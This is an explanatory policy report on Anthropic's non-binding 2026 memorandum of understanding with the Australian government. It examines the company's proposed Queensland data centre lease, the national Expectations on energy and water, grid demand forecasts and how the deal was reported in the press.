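# Anthropic's data centre and energy investment plans in Australia

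## Data centres, computing power and the National AI Plan

On 1 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding (the MOU) with the Australian government and said it was exploring investments in data centres and energy there. One large project followed in September, when the company signed a lease at the Western Downs Digital Park, a campus that the Singaporean developer Zerra DC wants to build on farmland in Queensland. The campus still has no planning approval. *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 November that the state government had directed the local council to delay its decision for 60 business days, which moves any ruling into 2027.

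### What an AI data centre is

A data centre is one or more buildings that house large numbers of computers and what they need to run continuously: a grid connection, transformers, batteries, backup generators, cooling plant and fibre-optic links. An AI data centre has the same parts but is designed around the specialised chips that do the calculations for large AI models. A cabinet of these chips draws many times the power of a cabinet of ordinary web servers, and nearly all of that power becomes heat that the cooling plant must remove.

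This is why the industry measures a data centre by electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW), and seldom by floor area or number of machines. Owners replace the chips every few years, but the wiring and cooling stay and limit how much computing the building can hold. Electricity bills and national statistics mostly report energy, which is power multiplied by time. A 1 MW load running for an hour uses one megawatt-hour, and a 1 GW load running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million megawatt-hours).

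A data centre can have several different megawatt figures, which news reports often confuse. IT capacity is the power that the computers alone can draw. The whole site needs more because of cooling and electrical losses. If these added 30%, a data centre with 100 MW of IT capacity would draw 130 MW from the grid with every machine running at full power. It would rarely draw that much, because operators install spare equipment in case something fails, reserve more grid connection than they need at first, and fill their halls over years. According to *Forecasting growing data centre demand* (2026), an explainer from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), data centres on the eastern grid used on average only about 27% of their connection capacity in the year to June 2026. AEMO expects a site to take five to ten years to reach its mature load. A gigawatt figure in a developer's announcement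 is therefore an upper limit, and actual use may stay well below it for years.

AI companies use data centres for both training and inference. Training produces a model by having many thousands of closely linked chips process a huge body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. No user is waiting on a training run, so a company can put it wherever power is cheap and can pause it, though doing so has drawbacks. Inference has to follow demand through the day. Being close to users also matters more for inference, because distance adds delay and some customers, including banks and government agencies, want their data to stay in the country.

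Whether a data centre mainly trains AI models or serves users matters to grid operators. *Data centre energy obligation* (2026), the Australian Energy Market Commission's advice to energy ministers, gives AI training and batch processing as examples of work that a data centre operator might shift to another time. A campus that mostly served users would probably have less room to do this.

### Renting, leasing and building

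An AI company can get computing capacity by renting it from a cloud company, leasing a building from a developer, or building its own data centre.

When an AI company rents computing power, a cloud company such as Amazon or Google owns the building and the chips and charges for their use. The cloud company pays for construction and takes the loss if the chips age faster than planned or the halls stand empty. The AI company needs little capital and can start quickly, but it pays the cloud company's margin and has less control over the hardware. Very large contracts make this division less clear, because an AI company that commits to pay for a fixed amount of capacity over many years takes on much of the risk of weak demand.

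Under a lease, the developer finds the land, applies for the approvals, arranges the power connection and raises the money to build. The tenant pays rent over a long term and typically brings its own chips, which can cost more than the building. The AEMC describes a common version, co-location, in which an operator leases space, power and cooling to several customers who install and manage their own servers. The developer bears most of the risk until the building opens, and loses money if a council refuses permission or construction runs over budget. Once it opens, the tenant usually owes the rent whether or not it still needs the computing power. A signed lease helps the developer raise money, because lenders are readier to finance a building that has a tenant. It is only limited evidence that the building will be completed, since a tenant does not normally pay for one that never opens.

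A company that builds its own data centres pays the full cost and bears all of these risks. In return, it controls the design and timetable and pays no margin to a landlord or cloud company.

In a briefing for its ministers, written before the April signing and later released under freedom-of-information law, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the United States as the only country so far where Anthropic was building its own data centres rather than buying space in other firms' buildings. The Queensland lease is consistent with that approach.

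Who controls the computers also affects how much a site can reduce its demand to help the grid. AEMC rated co-location providers low on flexibility because they cannot turn down work that belongs to their customers. It rated "hyperscale" operators, the large cloud and AI companies that run both the building and the computing, as moderate. A single AI company leasing an entire building falls between these categories. The tenant decides what the chips do and the landlord usually holds the grid connection, so both would have to agree to any promise to cut demand on a hot evening.

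### Who decides what in Australia

A large data centre in Australia needs consent from more than one level of government. State and territory planning law governs permission to build, and each state chooses which projects its own government assesses and which it leaves to local councils. The law firm Gadens compared the three largest markets in *Data centre planning and approvals* (August 2026). New South Wales assesses any data centre above 15 MW at state level, under guidelines specific to data centres. Victoria requires a planning permit but has a fast track for major projects, and objectors cannot challenge fast-track approvals in the state's planning tribunal. Queensland had no framework specific to data centres, so developers there go through ordinary development assessment. Where the more demanding "impact assessment" applies, members of the public who lodged submissions have broad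 rights of appeal.

As a result, the decision on one of the largest data centres proposed in Australia went to a regional council. The Queensland government is finalising rules that would move such approvals to the state, according to Constantin.

The federal government does not ordinarily decide whether a building can be built on a particular site. But it screens foreign investment, and under the national environment law, the EPBC Act, it can require a full assessment of a project that may significantly harm nationally protected species or places. Legislation setting mandatory national standards for the energy, water and land use of large data centres is due to go to Parliament in early 2027. In August 2026 the prime minister and the state and territory leaders, meeting as National Cabinet, agreed that this legislation should "complement, not duplicate" state planning and approval processes.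 A developer that meets the national standards will therefore still need a permit from a state or a council.

Electricity has a third arrangement, in which governments act together through a council of energy ministers. The National Electricity Market is the linked grid and wholesale market of Queensland, New South Wales, the Australian Capital Territory, Victoria, South Australia and Tasmania. Western Australia and the Northern Territory run separate systems. According to AEMO's *Market bodies*, governments set policy, AEMC makes the rules, AEMO operates the market, and the Australian Energy Regulator enforces the rules. A Parliament of Australia report explains that South Australia is the lead legislator for the National Electricity Law and the other participating jurisdictions apply what it passes. Changing that law requires the agreement of all participating jurisdictions, according to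 AEMC's *National governance*, so neither the Commonwealth nor Queensland can change it alone.

### The size of the industry

AEMO counted around 165 data centres in the National Electricity Market in 2026. They used about 5 TWh in the year to June, roughly 3% of the market's consumption. Their average monthly demand rose from nearly 200 MW in January 2018 to more than 700 MW. Data centres outside the market add very little to the national total. Oxford Economics' *Data Centres Energy Demand Outlook in Australia* (2026), a forecast made jointly with AEMO, gives 5.1 TWh for the market and 5.2 TWh for the whole of Australia.

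Constantin, citing Reuters, gives an operating capacity of about 1.6 GW across 163 data centres, more than twice the average power use that AEMO observed. The figures are compatible because capacity is the most power the buildings can support, and they draw less than that on average.

The Queensland proposal has a planned computing load of 1.44 GW, close to the combined capacity of every operating data centre in Australia. Most of the existing industry is in other states. New South Wales accounts for 66% of data centre demand in the market and Victoria for 30%, while Queensland accounts for 1%, an average draw of about 6 MW. Infrastructure NSW's *NSW releases data centre policy framework and guidelines* (2026) lists more than 60 data centres operating or under construction in New South Wales, and another 19 projects worth A$50.3 billion in the state's planning pipeline.

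Proposals run far ahead of construction. AEMO knew of 225 data centres in development with a combined capacity of 67 GW, about forty times what operates today. Much of this will never exist. Of the projects in development in AEMO's 2025 report, developers had cancelled 36% by the time of the next one. Oxford Economics adds that several developers may each lodge a request to serve the same expected demand. The forecasters therefore give each proposal a probability of going ahead, and they publish three scenarios for electricity use in the National Electricity Market:

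| Scenario | Year to June 2030 | Year to June 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower Growth | 10.5 TWh | 15.1 TWh |
| Step Change (central) | 15.5 TWh | 33.7 TWh |
| Accelerated Transition | 20.1 TWh | 52.5 TWh |

In the central case, data centres would use about 13% of grid electricity by 2036. The estimates for 2030 are firmer because most of the growth until then comes from existing sites filling up or expanding. After that, new sites drive the growth, and by 2036 the highest scenario is about three and a half times the lowest. The forecasts are also unsettled, as the central figure for 2036 rose 47% between the 2025 and 2026 forecasts.

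### The National AI Plan

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan*, published in December 2025, sets out the Australian government's policy on data centres. The Plan has three goals: to capture the opportunities of AI, to spread its benefits, and to keep Australians safe. Data centres come under the first, and the government argued that Australia suits them because it has available land, abundant potential for renewable energy, a stable legal system, access to advanced chips, and submarine cables to the rest of the region. It wanted the country to export computing power and become a regional hub for AI. That would be a considerable change, since Oxford Economics estimates that only 5% to 10% of current capacity may be serving users abroad.

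According to the National AI Plan, companies announced data centre investments between 2023 and 2025 that "could scale up to more than $100 billion". The Plan lists three of the announcements: A$20 billion from Amazon, A$5 billion from Microsoft, and an expansion by the data centre company Firmus that starts at A$4.5 billion and might reach A$73.3 billion. Together they come to A$98.3 billion if Firmus's expansion reaches its maximum, but A$29.5 billion if Firmus makes only its initial investment.

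The government made two promises in the Plan that are directly relevant to Anthropic. It promised to write national data centre principles with the states and territories, to clarify which investments would serve the national interest. The principles would cover sustainability "and other factors", including bringing new renewable energy online and using efficient cooling. The passage on them gives no quantities or deadline. The government was also "exploring opportunities" to coordinate approvals with the states and territories for projects that complied. It could offer little more than coordination, because the Commonwealth does not grant most of those approvals.

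The other promise was to work towards "collaborative arrangements" with leading international and domestic AI companies. The stated aim was to signal that Australia was willing to partner with them, to improve the country's AI capabilities and to uphold Australian standards. According to the Plan's introduction, Australia ranked third in the world for use of Anthropic's Claude after adjusting for population. On its page about the Anthropic arrangement, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes agreements of this type as high-level and not legally binding. The Plan also carries a notice that its publication does not commit the Commonwealth to any particular course of action.

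The government acted on both promises within four months. On 23 March 2026 it published the principles, which are also non-binding, as its "Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers". Nine days later it signed the MOU with Anthropic, the first of the collaborative arrangements.

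## What was signed and announced on 1 April 2026

Three texts came out of the meeting in Canberra, but the MOU is the only one both sides agreed to. Senator Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and innovation and for science, signed it for the Commonwealth, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the company. Anthropic published an announcement, dated 31 March because it was still the previous afternoon in California. Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, issued a media release.

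The texts differ most on investment. The MOU contains no plan to invest, Anthropic wrote that it was "exploring" investments, and Ayres spoke of "securing" them. Several press reports treated the texts as one agreement and credited Anthropic with promises it had not made.

### The clauses on infrastructure

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the full text as *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026). It has five short numbered parts, mostly about safety research, economic data, skills and help for start-ups. The word "investment" and the phrase "data centres" each occur once, the latter only as part of the title of the Expectations. The memorandum gives no sum of money, site, capacity or construction date.

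Clause 3.3 is the firmest of the MOU's infrastructure clauses. In it, Anthropic supports the Expectations and "will align its Australian operations with those expectations". This sentence covers more than the other infrastructure clauses combined, because under the Expectations data centre companies should fund their own renewable power, among much else. However, the Expectations are themselves non-binding, and the MOU sets up no reporting or checking to show whether Anthropic has complied. The MOU also doesn't define "operations". If Anthropic leases a building, the landlord may arrange the power supply, and the landlord's choices are not obviously part of Anthropic's operations.

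Clause 3.2 deals with energy directly but commits Anthropic to less. Anthropic "recognises the importance" of giving Australia more power lines and more electricity, especially from firmed renewables (wind and solar power backed by storage or other plant), and "welcomes opportunities" to talk to the government about planning that infrastructure. The company could meet the clause by attending those talks, without buying electricity from a new wind farm or paying for a power line. Anthropic had promised in the United States to cover the grid and generation costs its data centres cause. Australian officials understood the promise to extend to Australia, but it is not in the MOU.

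Clause 4.1 covers "forecasting infrastructure needs" for advanced AI in Australia and the wider region, and working on sustainable solutions that could make the country a "trusted regional hub". Under an earlier line of the MOU, both parties "intend to cooperate" on this, so the work falls on the government as much as on Anthropic. The clause could help planners, who have to guess which data centre proposals will go ahead, because a large AI company knows its own plans better than any forecaster does. But the MOU does not require Anthropic to provide any particular figures.

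In clause 5.2 Anthropic "intends to take steps towards" benefits for local industry and researchers "through access to its infrastructure". Anthropic had no data centre of its own in Australia when it signed, so "infrastructure" could mean computing capacity in a future building. It could also mean Claude, which researchers can use over the internet, and then Anthropic could meet the clause without building anything. Anthropic makes a firmer promise in the same clause to support skills development for workers.

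The word "investment" appears once, in clause 1.3, where Anthropic is "committed to upholding Australia's laws and values" in order to keep a "strong social licence for investment". Social licence means public acceptance of a business, beyond the legally required permits. The clause implies that Anthropic may want to invest and would need that acceptance, but it adds little to what the company must do, since the laws apply to it anyway. Clause 2.2 has Anthropic exploring ways to "expand its presence in Australia", which an office in Sydney would satisfy.

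### The legal terms

The MOU's closing passage describes it as "a statement of intent" that is "not intended to have legal effect", so neither side could sue the other for ignoring it. It gives Anthropic no "preferential treatment" when the Commonwealth buys goods and services, awards grants or makes regulatory decisions. Anthropic and its landlord therefore can't use it to claim easier foreign investment approval or an easier federal environmental ruling. State governments and local councils did not sign the MOU. The federal government remains free to deal with other companies in the same way, and neither party is bound to make any later arrangement.

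The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says on its web page *About the arrangements* that agreements of this type contain no financial commitments.

Officials expected the practical content to come later. *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), a briefing for the ministers, compared the MOU to a "head agreement" under which individual departments might negotiate detailed arrangements with Anthropic. Its examples were AI safety and public servants' use of AI. Treasury (2026), in a briefing of 30 March, called the MOU an "umbrella" for the same reason. Both briefings listed infrastructure and renewable energy among the MOU's subjects, but neither gave a data centre as an example of such an arrangement.

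### What Anthropic and the ministers announced

In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was "exploring investments in data center infrastructure and energy throughout the country", in line with the Expectations. This was the last item in a long paragraph about the MOU, after safety research and economic data. Anthropic had not announced a site, so "exploring" was a fair description.

Anthropic had already said in a statement on 10 March that it was "exploring opportunities to expand our compute capacity in Australia" (compute means computing power). It described its talks about longer-term infrastructure as early. Treasury attached this statement, which was about Anthropic's Sydney office, to its briefing. The April announcement went a little further by mentioning energy and by tying any investment to the Expectations, which the government had not yet published on 10 March.

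*New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton, 2026) quotes Ayres as saying that the government and Anthropic were working together to use AI responsibly, "securing investment into Australia's energy grid". No clause of the MOU secures such investment, though a company that built a data centre and followed the Expectations would have to pay for new power. The ministers were more exact when they welcomed Anthropic's commitment to align "any future Australian operations" with the Expectations, because "any" leaves open whether there would be a data centre.

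Most of what Anthropic announced that day concerned safety, data sharing and research rather than data centres. The company said it would share findings about the capabilities and risks of new models with the government's AI Safety Institute and take part in joint safety evaluations. It would also give the government Economic Index data on how people use Claude, starting with natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. Alongside the MOU, it announced A$3 million in Claude credits for four research institutions: the Australian National University, the Murdoch Children's Research Institute, the Garvan Institute of Medical Research and Curtin University.

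### The reported A$555 billion deal

Those credits were the only sum of money attached to the day's partnerships with research institutions, and the MOU does not mention them. Mediaweek's *Anthropic and Albanese shake hands on $555bn deal*, however, described an "agreement valued at $AU555 billion". That would be more than five times the National AI Plan's highest total for all data centre investments that companies had announced.

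Mizen (2026), reporting the signing for the *Australian Financial Review*, called Anthropic a "$US380 billion ($555 billion) tech giant", a figure that refers to the company's market value. Investors had set that value in a February funding round. A week before the signing, the same newspaper had converted the US$380 billion to A$537 billion, in an article that Treasury also attached to its briefing. The Australian figure changed with the exchange rate, as one would expect of a foreign company's valuation but not of a contract with the Australian government.

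Rintoul left out the specific number but still called the MOU a multi-billion dollar deal in *Anthropic seals new multi-billion dollar deal with Albanese government*. Nothing in the article adds up to billions, and Rintoul later correctly quoted Anthropic's sentence about exploring investments.

Other reports made smaller changes. iTnews' *Anthropic signs deal with federal government* reported Anthropic as saying it "would also target investments" in data centres and energy, which sounds like a decision to invest. Mizen wrote that the company had said it "will invest in renewable energy to power data centres". Clause 3.3 comes closest to that among the published texts, but it would require such spending only if Anthropic had data centres in Australia to power. *'Better world'*, by Wong and Shteyman of the news agency AAP, was closer to the agreement, opening with Anthropic agreeing to co-operate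 with Australia on AI safety.

### How the two sides negotiated the text

Freedom-of-information requests have since uncovered emails and briefings from several departments. They show that the government wanted investment from the start, and that less than three weeks before the signing, negotiators were still working out how the Expectations would fit into the MOU.

The talks began before the government announced in the National AI Plan that it would seek such agreements. Charlton met Anthropic in the United States in August 2025. On the eve of the Plan's release, an adviser in Ayres's office sent Anthropic an advance copy and mentioned their conversation about the MOU "a couple of weeks ago", according to emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). Other departments saw early drafts of the MOU before the end of 2025.

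On 3 February 2026, a general manager at the industry department gave colleagues across government two days to object to the "final drafts" of agreements with AI companies, according to an email released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026). She said that only minor changes had been made, some of them to match a letter of authority from the prime minister. On 6 February, a ministerial staffer told Anthropic that the government had accepted its edits "with only two minor exceptions". The government was also testing an additional clause, 5.3, on work with the Australian Public Service. On 11 February, the text had "in-principle support across the system", and the two sides were discussing when to sign. They considered an AI summit in India later that month, and 2 March, before settling on Amodei's visit to Canberra.

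Charlton met Amodei at the Indian summit on 18 February. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Anthropic* (2026) sets out the government's aims for the meeting, which were more ambitious than anything in the MOU. The government wanted Anthropic "to make major investments in ways that create benefits for Australia", including by being "additive to the energy grid". It also wanted to ask whether the company would repeat in Australia its United States commitments on grid costs, new generation and local communities. The MOU that Ayres signed six weeks later includes neither major investment nor the American commitments, except to the extent that clause 3.3 brings in similar demands through the Expectations.

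That clause seems to have taken shape in March. On 11 March Simon Writer, an acting deputy secretary in the industry department, asked Anthropic for a meeting to continue discussing the MOU, including how the "proposed Expectations can be recognised in the MOU". His colleagues began drafting a suggested edit the same day. The two sides met on the morning of 12 March, and the department agreed to send Anthropic a draft of the Expectations but did not commit to a date.

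The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Anthropic AI MOU* (2026), a set of released papers, records that the department consulted Anthropic while developing the Expectations. Anthropic therefore had a chance to comment on the rules before it agreed to follow them, and knew roughly what it was accepting. Governments often consult the companies that a policy will affect, and the papers do not show that Anthropic obtained any change.

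On 13 March Writer sent Anthropic an updated MOU and a confidentiality deed. On 25 March, two days after the government published the Expectations, Writer sent the company further documents, including one marked "Anthropic - March 2026 (Final)", in emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). Anthropic meanwhile offered to bring staff "involved in our datacenter investments" to Canberra and asked which departments would like to meet them. The offer suggests that the company had people working on the subject, but it doesn't show how far they had got.

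The briefing for the 1 April meeting, which was scheduled for twenty minutes, listed three aims for ministers: to encourage Anthropic to invest and operate in Australia in line with the national interest, to recognise the signing, and to stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Their suggested message was that the MOU was "a good start" and that the government was committed to "turn intent into action", including on investment. Officials did not regard the MOU as having secured an investment.

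Departments blacked out large parts of the released papers, including nearly all of the notes from the 12 March meeting, the sensitivities listed in the ministers' briefing, and the next steps planned for collaboration with Anthropic. They also withheld one of the things Anthropic wanted from the meeting with the prime minister. The legal grounds marked on the pages include information given in confidence, business affairs, the government's internal deliberations, and possible damage to national security or international relations. The redacted text could include discussion of a particular site or amount of capacity, so the absence of such discussion from the visible text is weak evidence that there was none.

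The industry department redacted a passage on Anthropic's building plans from its copy of a briefing, but part of the passage is legible in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's copy, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026). Anthropic had indicated that Australia was "high on its list of places to build data centres". The company was looking to spread its construction beyond the United States to democratic countries that shared its values. "High on its list" is stronger than "exploring", and ministers had the briefing when they described the agreement to the public. But the passage is an official's summary of what Anthropic had told the government, and a company has reason to sound keen when talking to a possible host.

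### Microsoft's agreement and others

According to the department's briefing for 1 April, the government was open to arrangements with companies other than Anthropic. The email of 3 February had already concerned agreements with "leading AI companies". Microsoft signed one on 23 April 2026, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published as *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026).

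The two MOUs plainly share a template. Their opening statements are nearly identical, including the clause on laws, values and social licence, which suggests that clause 1.3 was standard government wording and not something particular to Anthropic. The legal terms are almost the same too. The clauses on infrastructure differ more:

| Subject | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity | No clause | "Intends to continue investing" in Australian AI and cloud capacity, on top of A$5 billion announced in 2023 |
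| The Expectations | "Supports" them and "will align" its operations | "Supports and commits to meeting" them |
| Energy | "Recognises the importance" of more supply and transmission, with a focus on firmed renewables | "Will help to strengthen" supply and transmission, with a focus on "additional firmed renewables" |
| Forecasting | Forecasting needs, with both sides intending to cooperate | Both sides "will explore opportunities to collaborate" on forecasting |
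| Local access | "Intends to take steps" to give industry and researchers benefits through its infrastructure | "Will continue to support" development platforms and access programs for start-ups |

Microsoft's and Anthropic's wording differs substantially on energy. Microsoft commits to helping strengthen the supply, while Anthropic only agrees that a stronger supply matters. The word "additional" also matters because it points to power that would not otherwise have been built. A company that buys the output of an existing solar farm can call its electricity renewable while leaving less of it for other customers. Anthropic's wording is slightly firmer on forecasting, but this matters much less than the clauses on investment and power.

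Firmer language was easier for Microsoft, which had operated in Australia for more than 40 years and already had data centres there. Its promise to continue investing described what it was already doing, whereas Anthropic was only about to open an office. Neither document has legal effect, so the difference in wording shows what each company was willing to promise publicly more than what the government could make it do.

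On the day it signed its agreement, Microsoft also said it would invest A$25 billion in Australia, by 2029 according to Information Age. Ayres and Charlton, in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Microsoft*, welcomed the investment separately from the agreement. The MOU does not mention the A$25 billion, and the only amount in it is the older A$5 billion. Anthropic announced no comparable figure on 1 April, either in its agreement or separately.

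Two other memoranda are easy to confuse with these. Microsoft signed one on digital resilience in June 2026 with Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security. It covers secure cloud services, cybersecurity, AI and the protection of critical infrastructure (Tarre, 2026, *Microsoft & Australia sign digital resilience deal*).

OpenAI had signed its memorandum with NEXTDC, an Australian data centre company, in December 2025, the same week that the government released the National AI Plan. The government was not a party to the deal, but Ayres, Chalmers and Charlton welcomed it on the government's behalf in *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*. After 1 April, Anthropic still needed a similar agreement for computing power with a company that builds data centres.

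## What the government expects of data centre developers

In the MOU, Anthropic agreed to align its operations with the Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), a short document with no numerical targets. The Expectations cover new and expanded co-location sites, hyperscale operations and large AI computing centres ("AI factories"). They exempt small edge sites and companies' own on-site data centres.

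The document does not specify how a landlord and a tenant should divide the duties. Operators of each kind "should consider how these expectations apply in their contexts", so a tenant has to work out which duties are its own.

### The five expectations

**National interest.** Data centres should contribute to Australia's interests, including national security and data sovereignty. Operators should act in good faith, engage openly with local communities, protect personal data, prepare for disruptions and control who has physical or digital access. Some of this is already law. *Great expectations* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Clayton Utz, cites the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, which covers how operators manage and protect data.

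**Energy.** New data centres "should not place upward pressure on energy prices" and should help the energy transition. A large new customer can raise other people's bills in two ways. It may need power lines and substations whose cost the network spreads over all its customers, and its demand may push up the wholesale price if supply doesn't grow too. The government wants developers, together with regulators and power companies, to:

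- offset their demand by securing "new and additional" clean generation "and/or storage"
- pay their share of the cost of power lines and other grid infrastructure
- use efficient technology to keep demand and emissions down
- make the grid more stable, for example by cutting their use at peak times and sharing consumption data.

The wording on new supply is looser than ministers have suggested. It does not specify how much of its demand a developer must offset or when the new supply must be running. "And/or" also seems to let a developer offer only a battery, which stores electricity but does not generate it. In Ayres' *Press conference announcing Data Centre Expectations*, Charlton said data centres would have to meet "all of their new power demand from incremental renewable sources". A developer that offset half its demand with a new solar farm would not meet Charlton's description but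 could argue that it had met the written expectation.

The law firm Mallesons' *AI data centres in Australia* notes that the new power generation need not be on site or belong to the data centre operator, so a developer could contract with someone else's new wind or solar project. John Oh, a Commonwealth Bank analyst quoted in Southern Riverina News' *Energy red tape could stall AI data centre boom*, saw the key risk as data centre demand arriving before the new generation. Data centres would then compete with other customers for existing power until the new supply arrived.

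The cost of the line and equipment that connect one data centre to the grid is simple to assign. Mansour and colleagues point out that the National Electricity Rules already provide for developers to pay connection costs. But a big load may also require a stronger main grid, which many customers use. The phrase "their share" doesn't settle how to divide that cost, and Mallesons warn that allocating it to particular projects is difficult.

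Charlton argued that data centres could lower bills because the cost of poles and wires is largely fixed. Suppose a network costs A$1 billion a year to run and carries 10 TWh, so it must recover A$100 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre raises the volume to 12 TWh and the network needs no new equipment, the figure falls to about A$83. The saving disappears if the data centre adds to the evening peak and the network has to expand, which is why flexible demand matters. In *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC TV, Afternoon Briefing*, Ayres compared the idea to the requirements on the Boyne and Tomago aluminium smelters, which use about 10% of the electricity in Queensland and New South Wales respectively.

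In the mid-2026 *Speech to Sydney Institute*, Charlton called new supply, grid costs and flexible demand Australia's "triple lock", although the Expectations make none of them compulsory.

**Water.** The government expects data centres to minimise their water use through efficient cooling and to use non-potable water, such as recycled water, where possible. Developers should talk early to water utilities, communities and First Nations peoples about suitable locations, and choose secure water sources that fit local conditions. They should also pay their share of the cost of pipes and delivery, plan for drought and climate change, and report continuously on their water use and efficiency. As with energy, the document sets no limit on water use, either in litres or per unit of computing.

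A national limit on water use might not help much, because the problem is mostly local. Charlton said data centres used about seven gigalitres of water for cooling in 2024–25, roughly 1% of what mining consumed, but a single large site can strain a small town's supply. Closed-loop cooling systems recirculate their water instead of losing it to evaporation, and Charlton said they use up to ten times less than evaporative systems.

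**Skills.** The government expects operators to create fair, safe, secure and well-paid jobs, and to train Australians through apprenticeships and other structured programs. It also expects them to work with unions, governments and education providers to fill skills gaps. The document does not specify how many jobs or apprenticeships operators should create. Charlton conceded in the same speech that data centres employ remarkably few people once built.

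**Research and local capability.** The government expects large providers of computing power, including hyperscalers and "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing), to give Australian start-ups, innovative small businesses, researchers and not-for-profits access "on favourable terms". Anthropic may not fit this description exactly, since it mainly sells the use of its models rather than raw computing power. In April it gave four research institutions Claude credits, which serve a similar purpose but do not provide access to a data centre. The government also expects major investors to base engineers and researchers in Australia and buy from Australian suppliers.

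### Priority in federal assessments

The government will encourage developers to meet the Expectations by favouring the proposals "most closely aligned" with them. Commonwealth regulators will not prioritise energy-intensive proposals that are not closely aligned. The regulators will continue to take resilience and national security into account.

The Expectations do not replace existing laws, so a project that loses priority because it is poorly aligned with them can still win approval, though probably later than the developer hoped. Delay is expensive for a developer that has paid for land or promised a tenant an opening date.

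The threat has most force where a project needs a federal decision anyway, such as an assessment under the EPBC Act or foreign investment approval. According to Allens' *Navigating the six key issues affecting data centre investment and operation*, a foreign buyer of a direct interest in most data centre businesses needs the Treasurer's consent. Mallesons add that an approval to start a data centre generally gives the developer 12 months to begin operating, which the Treasurer can extend to 24. A foreign developer whose campus takes years to build may therefore have to go back to the Treasurer, giving the government further chances to bring up the Expectations.

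Federal priority does not help a development application before a state or council. Gilbert + Tobin's *NSW Government backs national expectations for new data centres development* (2026) concludes that the practical effect of the national expectations depends on what each state adopts. New South Wales quickly proposed five similar principles for its own planning guidelines. While still consulting on them, it announced that 15 applications worth A$51.9 billion had been endorsed for fast-track assessment.

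Queensland was slower to agree. Ayres said that "almost every state and territory" supported requiring developers to underwrite new generation and cover connection costs. When National Cabinet met in August, an ABC interviewer asked him whether the government needed to win the support of Queensland and the Northern Territory. Unless a state writes the Expectations into its planning rules, councils there have no clear reason to check whether an application meets them.

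### No test and no penalty

The Expectations do not define "energy-intensive" or explain how officials should decide whether a project is "closely aligned". If a campus uses almost no water but brings no new power supply, the document gives regulators no guidance on how to weigh one against the other. Developers receive no certificate of alignment, and they face no fine if they promise a wind farm but never contract for one.

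At the launch, a journalist asked why the government had left out targets for renewables and recycled water. Charlton replied that data centres differ too much in location and design for a single metric, and that the government wanted the highest standard each site could achieve rather than a minimum that every site could meet. This is a reasonable argument against a single national target, but the government also has no procedure for judging individual projects, which a case-by-case approach makes even more necessary.

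In *Interview with Sally Sara, Breakfast, ABC Radio National*, Sara asked Ayres what the penalty would be for ignoring the Expectations. He did not name one, but said that meeting them would become a requirement for building. When Sara asked whether this meant that projects would not be approved unless they complied, Ayres answered, "that is the direction that we're heading in".

The same gaps make Anthropic's promise in the MOU hard to check. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had consulted Anthropic during the drafting. In an email of 12 March, which the department later released, an official proposed thanking the company for its "previous engagement with us on the Data Centre Expectations".

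### Anthropic's promise on electricity prices

Anthropic had made a more specific promise in the United States. In *Covering electricity price increases*, it promises to cover the increases that its data centres cause in other consumers' bills. Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, dates the promise to 11 February but misdescribes it as one to cover the full cost of the electricity Anthropic's data centres use, which any customer pays anyway.

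| Subject | The Expectations | Anthropic's US promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grid costs | Developers cover "their share" of transmission and distribution | Anthropic pays for 100% of the upgrades needed to connect its data centres, through higher monthly charges |
| New supply | Additional clean generation, storage or both, to offset demand | Anthropic "will work to" bring new generation online to match its needs |
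| Price effects | No upward pressure on prices, but no method of compensation | Where new generation is not yet running, Anthropic works with utilities and outside experts to estimate and cover the effect of its demand |
| Peak demand | More flexible demand | Anthropic invests in systems that cut its use at peak times |

The American promise is stronger on money and covers the period that worried Oh, when a data centre is running but its new power supply is not. It is weaker on the type of energy because it does not require the new generation to be clean. A new gas plant could satisfy it but would not count as clean generation under the Expectations. Anthropic also promised to invest in local communities and use water-efficient cooling.

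How far Anthropic's promise applies depends on how it gets its computing power. It makes the commitments "directly" where it works with partners to develop data centres for its own workloads. Where it leases capacity in existing data centres, it is only "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. A new campus that a developer builds with Anthropic as a tenant seems closer to the first case, but the wording is ambiguous.

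Anthropic's page refers throughout to American infrastructure and ratepayers, but officials wrote in the ministers' briefing for 1 April that "Anthropic extends this commitment to Australia". Six weeks earlier the government was still planning to ask for this, so the company probably gave some assurance in between. The officials summarised the promise as paying "its share" of transmission and generation costs, which is vaguer than paying for 100% of grid upgrades. They did not record whether Anthropic would compensate Australian consumers for higher wholesale prices. Whether the Queensland project meets these terms depends on its contracts for power and grid connection.

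### Criticism from both sides

Environmental groups liked the aims of the Expectations but wanted them to have legal force. In *Data centres must face strict rules on energy and water*, Australian Conservation Foundation chief executive Adam Bandt welcomed the inclusion of additional renewable energy and efficient water use but called the document "a vague policy intervention". He wanted the law to compel developers to build the renewable power and water recycling that their data centres need. WWF-Australia's *WWF welcomes release of expectations for resource-hungry data centres* (2026) also called for enforceable rules.

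Bandt also complained that the government had listed no expectations about siting data centres to protect nature, sharing benefits with communities or consulting properly. This is only partly right, because the government does ask developers in the document to engage openly with communities and to talk with First Nations peoples about location in connection with water. The document does not mention keeping data centres away from valuable habitat.

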